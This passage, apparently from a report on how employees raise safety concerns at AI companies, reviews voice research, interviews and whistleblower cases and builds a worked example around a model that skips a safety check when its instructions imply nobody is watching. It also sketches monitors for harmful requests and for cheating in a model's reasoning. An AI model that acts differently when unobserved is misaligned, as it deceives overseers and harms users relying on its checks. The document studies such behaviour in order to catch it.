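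Economic language made no measurable difference in Mayer's early studies, though these results don't show that business arguments do harm. If the model's behaviour could lose the company a customer, a dissenter has no reason to hide that. But if she argues that a delay would be good for revenue, the lead can reply that it would be bad for revenue, and he probably knows the figures better than she does.

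### How rejected ideas stay alive

An idea that a manager turns down can still be carried out later. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno (2021) studied a team with members from several healthcare professions for 31 months and tracked all 208 ideas that people raised with those who had more authority. Most were rejected on the spot, but 49 of the ideas that seemed to have been rejected were eventually carried out.

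This method deals well with selection bias because the researchers recorded each idea when somebody first voiced it, so they counted the failures too. *Voice is not enough* (Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, 2024), a later review of how employees' ideas reach implementation, reports that fewer than one idea in four succeeded by this route, and that those took between 41 and 74 weeks.

The review lists four common reasons for the initial rejections, none of which requires anyone to be hostile to the idea itself. People thought the idea unimportant or impractical, or they didn't understand the work of the person proposing it. In other cases the idea would have taken away work that more powerful colleagues regarded as theirs, or given them work they didn't want.

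Colleagues kept rejected ideas going in five ways. They vouched for an idea repeatedly, or helped its proposer persist. They worked out the details together with those who would lose or gain work. They raised specific problems with the idea, which gave others something to solve. They also brought it back when a new event made it relevant again. An idea could survive even after its proposer had left the team.

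An engineer at an AI company might suggest putting every new model through a set of long tasks in which nobody appears to be watching, and the idea might get no further than the first meeting.

1. The head of testing says no, because the tests would use too much computing time.
2. A month later a colleague mentions the idea in another meeting, credits the engineer, and says she has seen odd behaviour in long tasks as well.
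3. Someone on the testing team objects that nobody has time to read the results. This sounds like a second rejection, but it turns a vague refusal into a problem that people can work on. Two engineers write a program that picks out the runs in which a model skipped a check.
4. The head of testing agrees to try fifty tasks, provided that her own team decides which ones.
5. In the autumn a customer complains that a model left out a step overnight. Somebody remembers the fifty tasks, and the company adds the full set to its standard tests.

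By then the model that first worried the engineer has been on sale for most of a year.

A real case in *Voice is not enough* shows the same dependence on allies. Medical assistants found that new software had intensified their work. Together with managers, they raised the problem and worked out how to pace the work better. The doctors leading the software project backed these solutions and put social pressure on other doctors who ignored the solutions, which the assistants could not have done themselves.

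Experiments by Bain and colleagues, which Satterstrom and colleagues also describe, give some evidence that allies help ideas succeed, rather than just being attracted to good ideas that would have succeeded anyway. People rated the same idea as better when a co-worker publicly endorsed it and credited its proposer than when nobody did. The proposer and the endorser both gained status. Allies may matter more to junior staff because, according to Morrison's review, supervisors give higher-status people more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status people do it more often.

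The long timescale is discouraging for the researcher with two weeks. She should probably ask one colleague whom the lead respects to endorse the request at the launch meeting. Her other ideas, such as a permanent test for the behaviour, can go through the slower process.

### One memo, written twice

Here is how she might write to her lead late at night, after he has called the records a curiosity. The memo and the people in it are invented.

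> You are about to release a model that deceives the people who are supposed to control it. I showed you eleven cases and you dismissed them because of the launch date. This company tells the world that it puts safety first. If that means anything, we have to stop the launch until we can prove that the model is safe.

Much of this may be fair, but the memo calls for proof that the model is safe, which no test can provide, so the lead can only refuse or give up the launch indefinitely. The memo also claims that the model deceives people, which eleven records don't establish, and he can reject the whole memo by rejecting that word. It presents him as the problem and includes no task he could delegate.

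She could write this the next morning instead:

> In eleven long runs, the model skipped a safety check after its instructions implied that nobody would look at the result. Priya reran three of them and saw the same thing, so it isn't a logging fault. We don't know how common it is. If it is common, customers who leave the model working overnight will lose a check they rely on, and they may not find out until the model has done serious damage. We have said publicly that we test our safeguards before release, but our standard tests are too short to cover this one. I'm asking you to move the launch from Tuesday to Friday. Priya has agreed to run 300 long tasks with instructions of this kind and send you the count by noon on Thursday. If the model skips the check in more than three of them, I think we should hold the release until we have a fix. If it's three or fewer, I'll drop the request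 to delay. Can you tell me today whether you agree with that limit?

In the second memo, the writer still asks for a delay, but one that has an end. The writer cites the company's public commitment without accusing anyone of breaking it, and includes an ally who has checked the finding. The lead knows what he has to decide and when. He also has to say in advance what result would change his mind, which the Thiokol managers never told their engineers before the Challenger launch.

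If the model skips the check in 3% of such tasks, 300 runs will turn up nine cases on average, and the test will wrongly clear the model only about one time in fifty. If the true rate is 0.3%, the test will hold up the launch only about one time in seventy-five. At a true rate of 1%, either result is quite possible. Even a rate of 0.3% may be far too high for a model that handles millions of tasks, so she should base the limit on how much harm one skipped check could do, rather than pick a round number she thinks he will accept.

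### Whether a softer message loses the danger

One objection is that people who learn to write the second memo may gradually stop saying anything alarming. "The model may do serious damage" becomes "there may be some reliability issues", and then "we recommend further testing". The lead grants the request because it has become trivial, and everyone feels that the company has listened. Even the dissenter may not notice that the warning is gone, since each edit made the memo easier to accept.

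The studies do little to answer this objection. Burris recorded how managers rated employees and their ideas, Mayer tested whether an appeal was effective, and Satterstrom followed ideas until somebody carried them out. A message that won more approval by leaving out the worst possibility would count as a success in any of these studies. To measure what is lost when an employee softens a message, a researcher would have to ask managers afterwards what they thought could go wrong and compare their answers with what the employee believed.

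Some evidence also favours being blunt. *Voice is not enough* cites work on training healthcare staff to speak up, in which assertiveness and persistence helped others to hear concerns about safety. This seems to conflict with Burris's results, though the two may be compatible, because in an operating theatre a hint can fail within seconds and being liked less afterwards matters little. The review by Psych Safety also distinguishes suggestions for improvement from warnings about problems, which have different causes and different results. Giving a warning tends to make the speaker more anxious, while making a suggestion tends to make them proud, so people have a reason to turn warnings into suggestions regardless of what the manager needs to know.

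Morrison regards the reporting of misconduct and other ethical problems as the biggest gap in the research. The standard questionnaires cover speaking up to help the organisation but include little about fraud or harassment, where speaking up may go against the organisation's immediate interests. A warning that could delay a profitable model falls partly into the same gap. We know much less about how to tell an executive that a product could kill someone than about how to get a better rota adopted.

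The researcher may be able to limit the damage by sending the second memo, which leaves out the blame and the word "deceives" but describes the danger more exactly in its first paragraph than the accusation did. Before sending it, she could show it to a colleague who hasn't seen the records and ask what might happen if the company launched on Tuesday anyway. If the colleague says "not much", the researcher has softened the memo too far.

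## Interviews with safety and ethics staff at AI companies

Findings from restaurants and hospitals may not apply well to companies that race to release new software. Several researchers have interviewed people who raise concerns inside technology companies. Most interviews date from 2022 and 2023, and many interviewees worked on "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Someone who checks a hiring tool for racial bias and a researcher whose model skips safety checks worry about different harms, but both need a product team to spend time on the problem before a launch.

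### Agreement without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams agreeable, though they met some defensiveness. Their main difficulty was that senior managers had given them no authority to require changes and few resources to make changes themselves.

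Results therefore depended on diplomacy and on who happened to care, so the same problem might get fixed on one team and ignored on another. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave would find out who had the most influence on a team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation. Another, Ayesha, needed engineers' help but had to avoid asking too often. Both were doing what the hospital managers in the research on issue selling did, except that it took up much of their working day.

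Ali and colleagues explain this as decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result. A school principal, for example, can announce a new way of teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone uses it. An AI company has a gap between policy and practice if it publishes a fairness principle and never tests for fairness. If it tests every model, files the results and releases the models unchanged, the gap is between practice and result. A dissenter may find this second gap harder to challenge, because the company can truthfully reply that it investigated the concern.

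Decoupling can happen even when a company acts in good faith. Ali and colleagues found that their interviewees did sometimes get products changed. They therefore think it is too simple to accuse companies, as critics often do, of "ethics washing", or exaggerating their interest in ethics for the sake of their reputation. They describe three barriers that made it difficult to get products changed.

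The first was that launches came before everything else. Product managers controlled the time and money, and they resisted anything that would delay a release. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection was most disruptive. One director said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up there. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

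Ethics was also hard to measure, and these companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. The Thiokol engineers had faced much the same burden of proof.

Quantifying a concern can help get it discussed, but it may also narrow what counts as a concern. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that the usual reliance on quantified reports makes lived experience seem less legitimate as evidence. Eleven strange records could similarly be given less weight than a table of passed tests.

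The third barrier was constant reorganisation. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. Reorganisations also broke up the relationships staff relied on. A rejected idea may take a year or so to gain acceptance, as in the healthcare team that Satterstrom and colleagues followed. At a company that reorganises every few months, the idea's supporters might therefore have to persuade several managers in turn.

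Without a formal process for raising concerns, staff had to take the risk of raising them individually. Dave left a company where he had started the work on AI ethics because he expected to be the one who would spot a problem just before or after a launch, and would then have to act as a whistleblower without protection. Ayesha, a Black woman, said the people most committed to the work often came from marginalised groups and had experienced discrimination themselves. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines, as evidence of the risk people from these groups take. If Ayesha is right, some of the people best placed to notice a harm also face the most risk in reporting it, though twenty-five interviews can't show how much greater their risk is.

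### Fear of bad publicity

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) examines what had persuaded companies to take responsible AI more seriously. It draws on interviews, held between July and September 2023, with 16 people from 13 companies who had some control over their company's responsible AI priorities or knew how it set them.

All 16 interviewees named the fear of bad publicity. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one of them called this the most effective thing. Such a list serves as external validation for a company that has not had an accident of its own. It probably also helps because staff can use it to raise a concern without accusing anyone present.

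One company was working on responsible AI but avoided talking about it or doing anything visible, for fear that journalists would criticise the work as inadequate. One participant said companies also worry that even a weak lawsuit could expose embarrassing documents. Such a company might well discourage staff from writing concerns down, which would leave a dissenter without a record.

A list of failures is less useful for harms that have not happened yet. A dissenter who fears such a harm has to argue from near misses or from a partly similar failure elsewhere.

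Participants also mentioned the law, customers, and the chance to look better than rivals that had cut their ethics teams. Three participants had succeeded by combining a number with a story about what a user experiences. The researcher could do this by combining the count from 300 runs with one of her eleven records.

Some tactics were more mundane. One participant offered teams less compliance paperwork if they could show that they had dealt with ethical concerns. Another used "time-boxes", in which a team agreed to delay a release by a fixed number of weeks and spend that time working on the problem. Teams accepted this more readily because they knew when the delay would end. But a team can work hard for those weeks and fix nothing, so it would be safer to agree on a required test result as well as a date.

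### What later studies add

These interviews are now more than three years old. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, and found progress. In the earlier studies, fairness tests often happened because one person cared or an outsider had already reported a problem. From 2023 onwards, many interviewees described established procedures and specialist jobs. At some companies, good documentation counted towards a person's performance targets.

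The main complaint has lasted, however. More than 120 of the 161 studies, including some from 2024 and 2025, reported that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing AI. Staff also worried that the new procedures were turning into box-ticking. The two findings are consistent if companies' practices now partly match their policies but still don't produce the intended results. A dissenter in 2026 is more likely than one in 2019 to have a formal way to raise a concern, but using it may not lead to a decision.

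Deng and colleagues also collected the arguments staff used to win support, which included reputation, regulation and requests from customers. For example, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once teams could see that customers wanted it. Several of the studies warn that arguments from profit tend to produce only superficial changes, because the company stops when the work no longer pays.

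The evidence for all these arguments is weaker than one would expect from 161 studies. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. We therefore know a lot about what staff think persuaded their managers, but very little about what would have happened if they had argued differently.

### From a software bug to the whole business

How far a concern gets may depend more on how much of the business it calls into question than on how someone argues for it. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. Some concerns were about a bug, others about a feature or an entire product, and others about the company's reason for existing.

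One engineer got very different responses to two concerns he raised. The first was a possible bug in software that simulated construction cranes. Several well-known crane accidents had made everyone anxious to get the simulations right, so the company investigated at once and found a data entry error. The second was about a feature a client wanted, which rounded the coordinates of houses and would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested that the software flag doubtful cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

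The same man raised both problems, was right to do so, and proposed a modest technical fix for the second. The cases differed in other ways too, but the crane bug threatened something the company already wanted, while the coordinates were a problem only for other people.

Engineers had less success with wider concerns. One at a payday lender objected to the business itself and concluded that this was "not really a concern you can raise", since he would be asking the founders to close the company. Even engineers who were in demand often couldn't get their concerns resolved. Money and immigration status limited what they dared to do. A worker on an employer-sponsored visa may have to leave the country if he loses his job and can't quickly find another. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems is of little use unless the engineers also have the power to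 get those problems fixed.

A concern can also be dropped before anyone has discussed whether it is true. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied 16 people in three company teams and one group of activists. Each team played a card game in which players imagine what could go wrong with an AI product. In interviews afterwards, the company staff compared the game with their usual discussions at work, where they said people put some concerns aside as outside the project's scope. Such a concern may still be right, even if the team can't do anything about it. If every team puts the same concern aside, no team is responsible for it.

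People also adjusted what they said to who was listening. One woman discussed privacy and fairness with her whole group but talked to only some of them about AI replacing workers. Others spoke more freely because their boss wasn't there, although members of one team that played with its manager said they didn't hold back.

During the game, a man told his colleagues that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. They had often discussed safety together, but he had never mentioned this before. Talking was easier during the game because nothing depended on the conversation, and for the same reason Widder and colleagues doubt that such games will change products directly. But players did find out who shared their worries. A single ally helped Asch's students a great deal, so the researcher might try to find out over lunch which of her colleagues share her concerns, well before she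 needs support at a launch meeting.

### An insider's account from Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies what happens inside AI models, is more hopeful about what staff can achieve. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described how safety staff gain influence. This is one man's view of his current employer, which has an established safety team. But he deals with the most advanced models and the most serious risks, which the other interviewees mostly did not.

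Nanda warns against thinking of a large company as a single decision maker. Once a company has more than about a thousand people, it has to delegate decisions to many busy managers with different responsibilities, and a dispute goes to someone more senior only if it is important or the managers can't agree. A refusal from one manager therefore isn't necessarily the company's final answer.

He used to assume that somebody was already doing any safety work that would make money, and that nobody would allow the rest. He now thinks this is badly wrong. Companies generally don't employ people to search the whole organisation for useful work that everyone has missed. Machine learning engineers also tend to fix the problems they can see today, which is often sensible but means they get to slow or subtle dangers late. So a lot of safety work doesn't get done because nobody is responsible for it,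 even when there is no opposition to it.

Nobody at Bristol had been responsible for comparing its death rate with other hospitals' either. At an AI company, the researcher may find that no one ever decided against testing models on long tasks. If so, she needs to find someone to do the testing or get permission to do it herself, but she doesn't need to win an argument about it.

Nanda also recommends becoming a technical adviser whom decision makers trust to say both when a danger is real and when somebody is scaremongering. Her warnings are more informative because managers have seen her dismiss false alarms. But she may become reluctant to raise uncertain concerns for fear of damaging her reputation.

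Nanda's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a more sceptical view from Beth Barnes, who runs the AI evaluation organisation METR. By Wiblin's account, Barnes thinks many technical people join AI companies hoping to influence big decisions, but may lack the political skills to do so and spend the time it would take on research. Nanda saw some truth in this and replied that most safety staff at DeepMind don't try to influence such decisions. He said a few senior people deal with the rest of the company, and the others give them evidence and working code.

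### What decision makers ask about a safety technique

Nanda describes four things that matter to the people who decide whether to use a safety technique in a major model:

- Effectiveness: whether the technique solves the problem, and whether it is a problem they care about.
- Side effects: whether it makes the model worse for ordinary users.
- Running cost: how much it adds to the cost of operating the model. Extra training examples add almost nothing, while having a second large model read every request is expensive.
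- Implementation cost: how much work it takes to build the technique into the company's systems, and how many other teams it affects.

Researchers outside companies often overlook the last of these. A technique that changes the calculations inside a model may need very little computing power, but to use it, engineers have to alter complicated code that many other teams depend on. Those teams may resist because the change could break something. A separate program that only reads the model's text is easier to add.

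Suppose an engineer has built a monitor that flags requests for help with cyberattacks. In a test on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, it catches 900 of the harmful ones and flags only one of the harmless ones. Almost every flag is correct, so she proposes that the company block whatever the monitor flags.

The company's model receives 100 million requests a day, of which only 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90 of those, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 100,000 requests. Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If the company blocks every flagged request, it turns away about 100,000 harmless ones a day. If staff review them instead, at one minute each, it needs more than 200 people working full time.

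The monitor is as accurate as it was in the test, but harmful requests made up half of the test and only one in a million real requests. Even a tiny error rate on harmless requests therefore produces far more false flags than correct ones. Nanda says research papers often don't check how a monitor behaves on normal traffic. An insider has the advantage of knowing that managers will ask about this.

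She could set the monitor to flag only the clearest cases, or pass everything it flags to a slower, more accurate second check. In the table, the stricter setting is assumed to catch 70% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless ones. The second check is assumed to keep 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
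|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor as first proposed | 90 of 100 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Stricter setting | 70 of 100 | about 10,000 | 0.7% |
| First monitor plus second check | 81 of 100 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |

With the second check, two or three people can review every flag. Even if this check costs fifty times as much per request as the monitor, it reads only one request in a thousand, so it adds about 5% to the cost of monitoring. The assumed 1% may be optimistic, though, because the second check is more likely to flag a harmless request if the monitor has already flagged it.

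That deals with side effects and running cost. To reduce the work of implementing it, she makes both checks read only text and writes the code herself, so the other engineers only have to review it. For the first month, the system records its flags but blocks nothing, so everyone can see how many false alarms it raises on real traffic before any customer is affected.

She also needs allies. Nanda thinks it is very useful to find people who want the same technique for their own reasons, even if those have little to do with safety. In this example, the fraud team has for months wanted a way to find fake accounts. It can use the same system with a different list of things to look for, so the team agrees to help maintain the system. When the engineer later wants to watch for a more dangerous behaviour, she can ask for a small addition to something the company already runs.

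The drawback of the second check is that the system now misses 19 harmful requests a day instead of 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the requests could do. If they could at worst deface a website, the second check is clearly worth using. If even one could help someone shut down a hospital, the company might do better to hire more reviewers or stop the model from helping with this kind of request at all.

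### Concerns that would stop the product

Everything in the example makes the product easier to sell. One could object that Nanda's approach works only for concerns whose solutions help sales, and leaves out the most important concerns, where the right answer is to stop.

Much of the interview evidence supports the objection. One of Wang's participants said of their team, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." The participant regretted that such compromises would never achieve anything radical, but thought product teams would otherwise ignore their team. Several people told Ali and colleagues about features for which the best solution was not to use AI at all, which no improvement to the model could achieve. The crane bug and the payday lender show the same pattern. Someone who learns which concerns succeed may also stop raising the others, so that after a few years the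 company never hears them.

Nanda answers that people who want better models and people who want safer ones share a lot of common ground. For example, he would like staff at any lab to work on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, because customers dislike cheating now and the same monitor could catch more serious misbehaviour later. He also says that safety teams can work on dangers nobody else considers urgent yet, so that a solution is ready in time. This answers only part of the objection, because it doesn't help when a model is about to launch and the danger has no solution yet.

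For such cases he puts more weight on written risk frameworks, in which a company sets danger levels in advance and the protections required at each. He calls the effect a managed crisis. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early warning level for cyberattacks, there was suddenly a lot of interest in developing protections before a model became dangerous without them. A dissenter can then rely on the threshold instead of personal influence, because she only has to show that the model has reached it. But the company chooses the thresholds and can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

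People sometimes stop things without a framework. A programmer who worked on hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update. But he was challenging only one update, and they couldn't easily ignore a threat to patients. Widder and colleagues found that engineers who objected to a company's whole business saw few options besides leaving.

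So the objection seems largely right about stopping a product, though not about adding safeguards to it. The researcher can use Nanda's approach to get the long tests run, since customers also want a model that completes its checks. If the results are bad enough that the company shouldn't release the model, she needs to say so separately. Otherwise her managers may agree to a monitor and believe they have dealt with the concern.

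### Who is missing from the interviews

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements, advice from their company's lawyers or worries about privacy. Four participants refused to be recorded. Some teams Widder asked to play the card game also refused, because their work was too sensitive.

The people who refused interviews might have had the worst experiences, which would make companies look better in these studies than they are. Contented staff might also have seen no reason to reply, which would have the opposite effect. We can't tell which is more common, but confidentiality agreements probably keep interviewees from sharing the most specific stories about unreleased models, which would be the most useful here.

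Few of the participants resemble the researcher in the example. Half of Wang's participants worked in finance, entertainment or electronics. Only one of the 21 engineers in the 2023 interviews worked for a very large technology company at the time. Just nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from Asia, so the findings may not apply to Chinese developers.

The interviews also include few decision makers. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Some concerns that staff believed managers had rejected may never have reached anyone who could act on them.

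Most of the research also focuses on committed advocates. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that methods which help these "champions" may not suit the larger number of staff who come across a problem while doing other work. There may be many such staff. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, reported in IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. Studies of committed advocates are unlikely to include a developer who feels that regret once and goes back to work.

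## Individual warnings and resignations at AI labs

People who resign from AI companies with a warning, or are dismissed after giving one, usually leave an extensive public record. Their cases are the best-documented examples of dissent at these companies, but also the most open to selection bias, because a developer who regrets a project and goes back to work leaves no public record.

### What collections of cases can show

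*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases picked at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation (the range allows for missing information). About half saw their careers suffer, and four received death threats.

Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. This shift doesn't prove that internal reporting fails, because selection bias could explain much of it. Lists of notable whistleblowers consist largely of people who kept going after nobody inside had acted. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only successful and famous cases, but add that a study without the bias towards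 fame found the same shift. The shift is probably real, but it can't be used to estimate how often a first report leads to no action.

Beri and Baker also cite figures that suggest how much such lists leave out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers, or about one for every 530 tips. This ratio is not a success rate, since many tips are mistaken and some may lead to action without an award. But someone who knew only about the 47 award recipients would misjudge what usually happens to a tip.

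The AI Whistleblower Initiative helps insiders at AI companies find legal and other support. It has published a collection of six named cases and 16 anonymous reports from AI and technology companies. It found that all six named cases had some impact on the company involved.

AIWI's 22 cases can't show that whistleblowing usually works. AIWI counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and a case needs some publicity to get into the collection, so almost any case in it would count as having an impact. AIWI also chose the 22 from more than 70 it found, and it didn't ask the companies whether they had already planned the changes. A fair test would list people when they first raised a concern and follow all of them, as Satterstrom and colleagues did with the healthcare team's ideas.

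By a stricter count, based on AIWI's descriptions, a product changed or ended in three of the six cases. Google dropped a censored search engine for China after Jack Poulson resigned over it, Tesla recalled two million vehicles after Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems, and Microsoft altered an image generator. Krupski won two legal cases but was still out of work when AIWI wrote about him.

The collection is also unclear about whether people raised their concerns internally first. AIWI wrote in its announcement that all six did, but its case list records only external channels for two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen.

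Anonymous reports have become more common than named ones, according to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, perhaps because they offer some protection from retaliation. But that protection is limited. One of the 16 reports concerned a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI's security team had allegedly built to identify employees who could have seen leaked information.

### Gebru and Jones

Timnit Gebru co-led a team on AI ethics at Google and in 2020 co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Her manager approved it, but executives then blocked its publication, according to AIWI. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that she and her co-authors had left too little time for review and had ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient. Gebru set conditions for staying, including being told who had objected, and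 said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google said it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her.

About 7,000 people signed an open letter, and members of Congress asked Google for an explanation. Google reorganised its work on AI ethics, and AIWI credits the case with contributing to a new responsible AI unit. But the paper had raised concerns about the models themselves, and Google went on building larger ones. A reorganisation can be a real response to a concern, but the interviews with responsible AI staff showed that its details determine whether anyone gains the power to change a model.

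Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found that its image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which had made the underlying model. Unsatisfied, he wrote to US senators and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, in early 2024. Microsoft said it had internal channels for investigating such problems. OpenAI said the technique he had reported did not bypass its safeguards.

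Jones had wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer. Microsoft never did, but it updated some of the safety features, and AIWI lists him as still working there. He had a big advantage over most dissenters in AI because a journalist with an ordinary account could check his claim by entering a similar request. The researcher with eleven records of an unreleased model can't offer outsiders that kind of check, but she can give colleagues the exact instructions she used so they can repeat the test.

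### The computing power promised to Leike's team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In terms of the four steps of a hearing, OpenAI had received the concern and publicly committed resources to it.

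Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Journalists later reported that the team never received the promised 20%. Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

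Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups, so the most visible change went against what he wanted. Later that month, the company set up a Safety and Security Committee. His resignation may have contributed to that, but outsiders can't tell because other controversies occurred around the same time.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promised computing power might have become a much smaller share of the company's total. The promise covered 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If the company's total doubled every year, that amount would be only 5% of the total by July 2025. A dissenter whose company offers resources should ask how much the team will get each month, when it will start, and who can release it if another team wants the same machines.

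### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and AI forecasting at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI that matches people at most tasks. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reconstructs what happened next.

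On 11 May Kokotajlo confirmed in an online comment that he had put equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth at risk by not signing the exit agreement. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff who refused to sign could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Those who signed couldn't criticise OpenAI or mention that the agreement existed. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the report.

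The next day, Altman announced that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the clause, although Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled vested equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and promised to release most people who had signed it. Anthropic removed similar terms from its own agreements.

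OpenAI dropped the clause a week after Kokotajlo's comment. Documents proved that the clause existed, OpenAI could remove it without delaying any product, and nearly every employee had a financial interest in its removal. His larger concern, that OpenAI was putting speed ahead of safety, had none of these advantages and brought no comparable change, but it led him to help organise the Right to Warn letter that June.

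More than 500 people may have signed the agreement before he refused, and only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them from it. The others may have had no reason to announce a release. But the agreement kept signers silent, so outsiders would never have heard about anyone who objected privately and then signed, which is partly why his refusal became famous.

### Dismissals with disputed reasons

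Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's team, wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI was doing far too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its technology. By his account, he shared it with some board members after a serious security incident and received a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. At the time it was unclear what he had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

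Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the security memo was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI says his concerns did not lead to his departure. That June he published a long essay that reached a much wider audience than the memo, but there is no public evidence that either changed OpenAI's security.

Ryan Beiermeister was vice president of the team that set rules for how people could use OpenAI's products. She told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow sexual content. In early January 2026, after she had taken a leave of absence, OpenAI fired her, alleging sex discrimination against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false". According to Futurism, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

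Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, and the timing is only limited evidence. Someone in her job is supposed to object to product plans, so if she objected to several a year, her dismissal would have followed an objection whatever the reason for it. OpenAI's treatment of employees who faced a similar allegation but had not opposed a product would be better evidence.

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, were also in contact with outsiders. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected them of passing details of a model's design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. The three deny breaking any rules. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluator METR, says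 the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Financial Express quotes OpenAI as saying that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. OpenAI has not said what the breach was.

Whoever is right, consulting an outside expert is the most obvious way to validate a concern, but it is also when a dissenter is easiest to dismiss. The researcher with eleven records should get written permission that names whom she may talk to and what she may share. If the company refuses, she can at least show that she asked.

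### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Most of the prominent researchers who had left with public warnings worked on safety, while Coxon had helped to make the models more capable. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although he still held equity in OpenAI.

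Coxon discussed his decision with many colleagues before he left. He told TIME, in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that they broadly agreed the industry was taking serious risks, but had accepted the race and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. He also said that people at Anthropic debated these risks openly. In a sense, then, his concern had been heard, since the people around him already understood it and many shared it.

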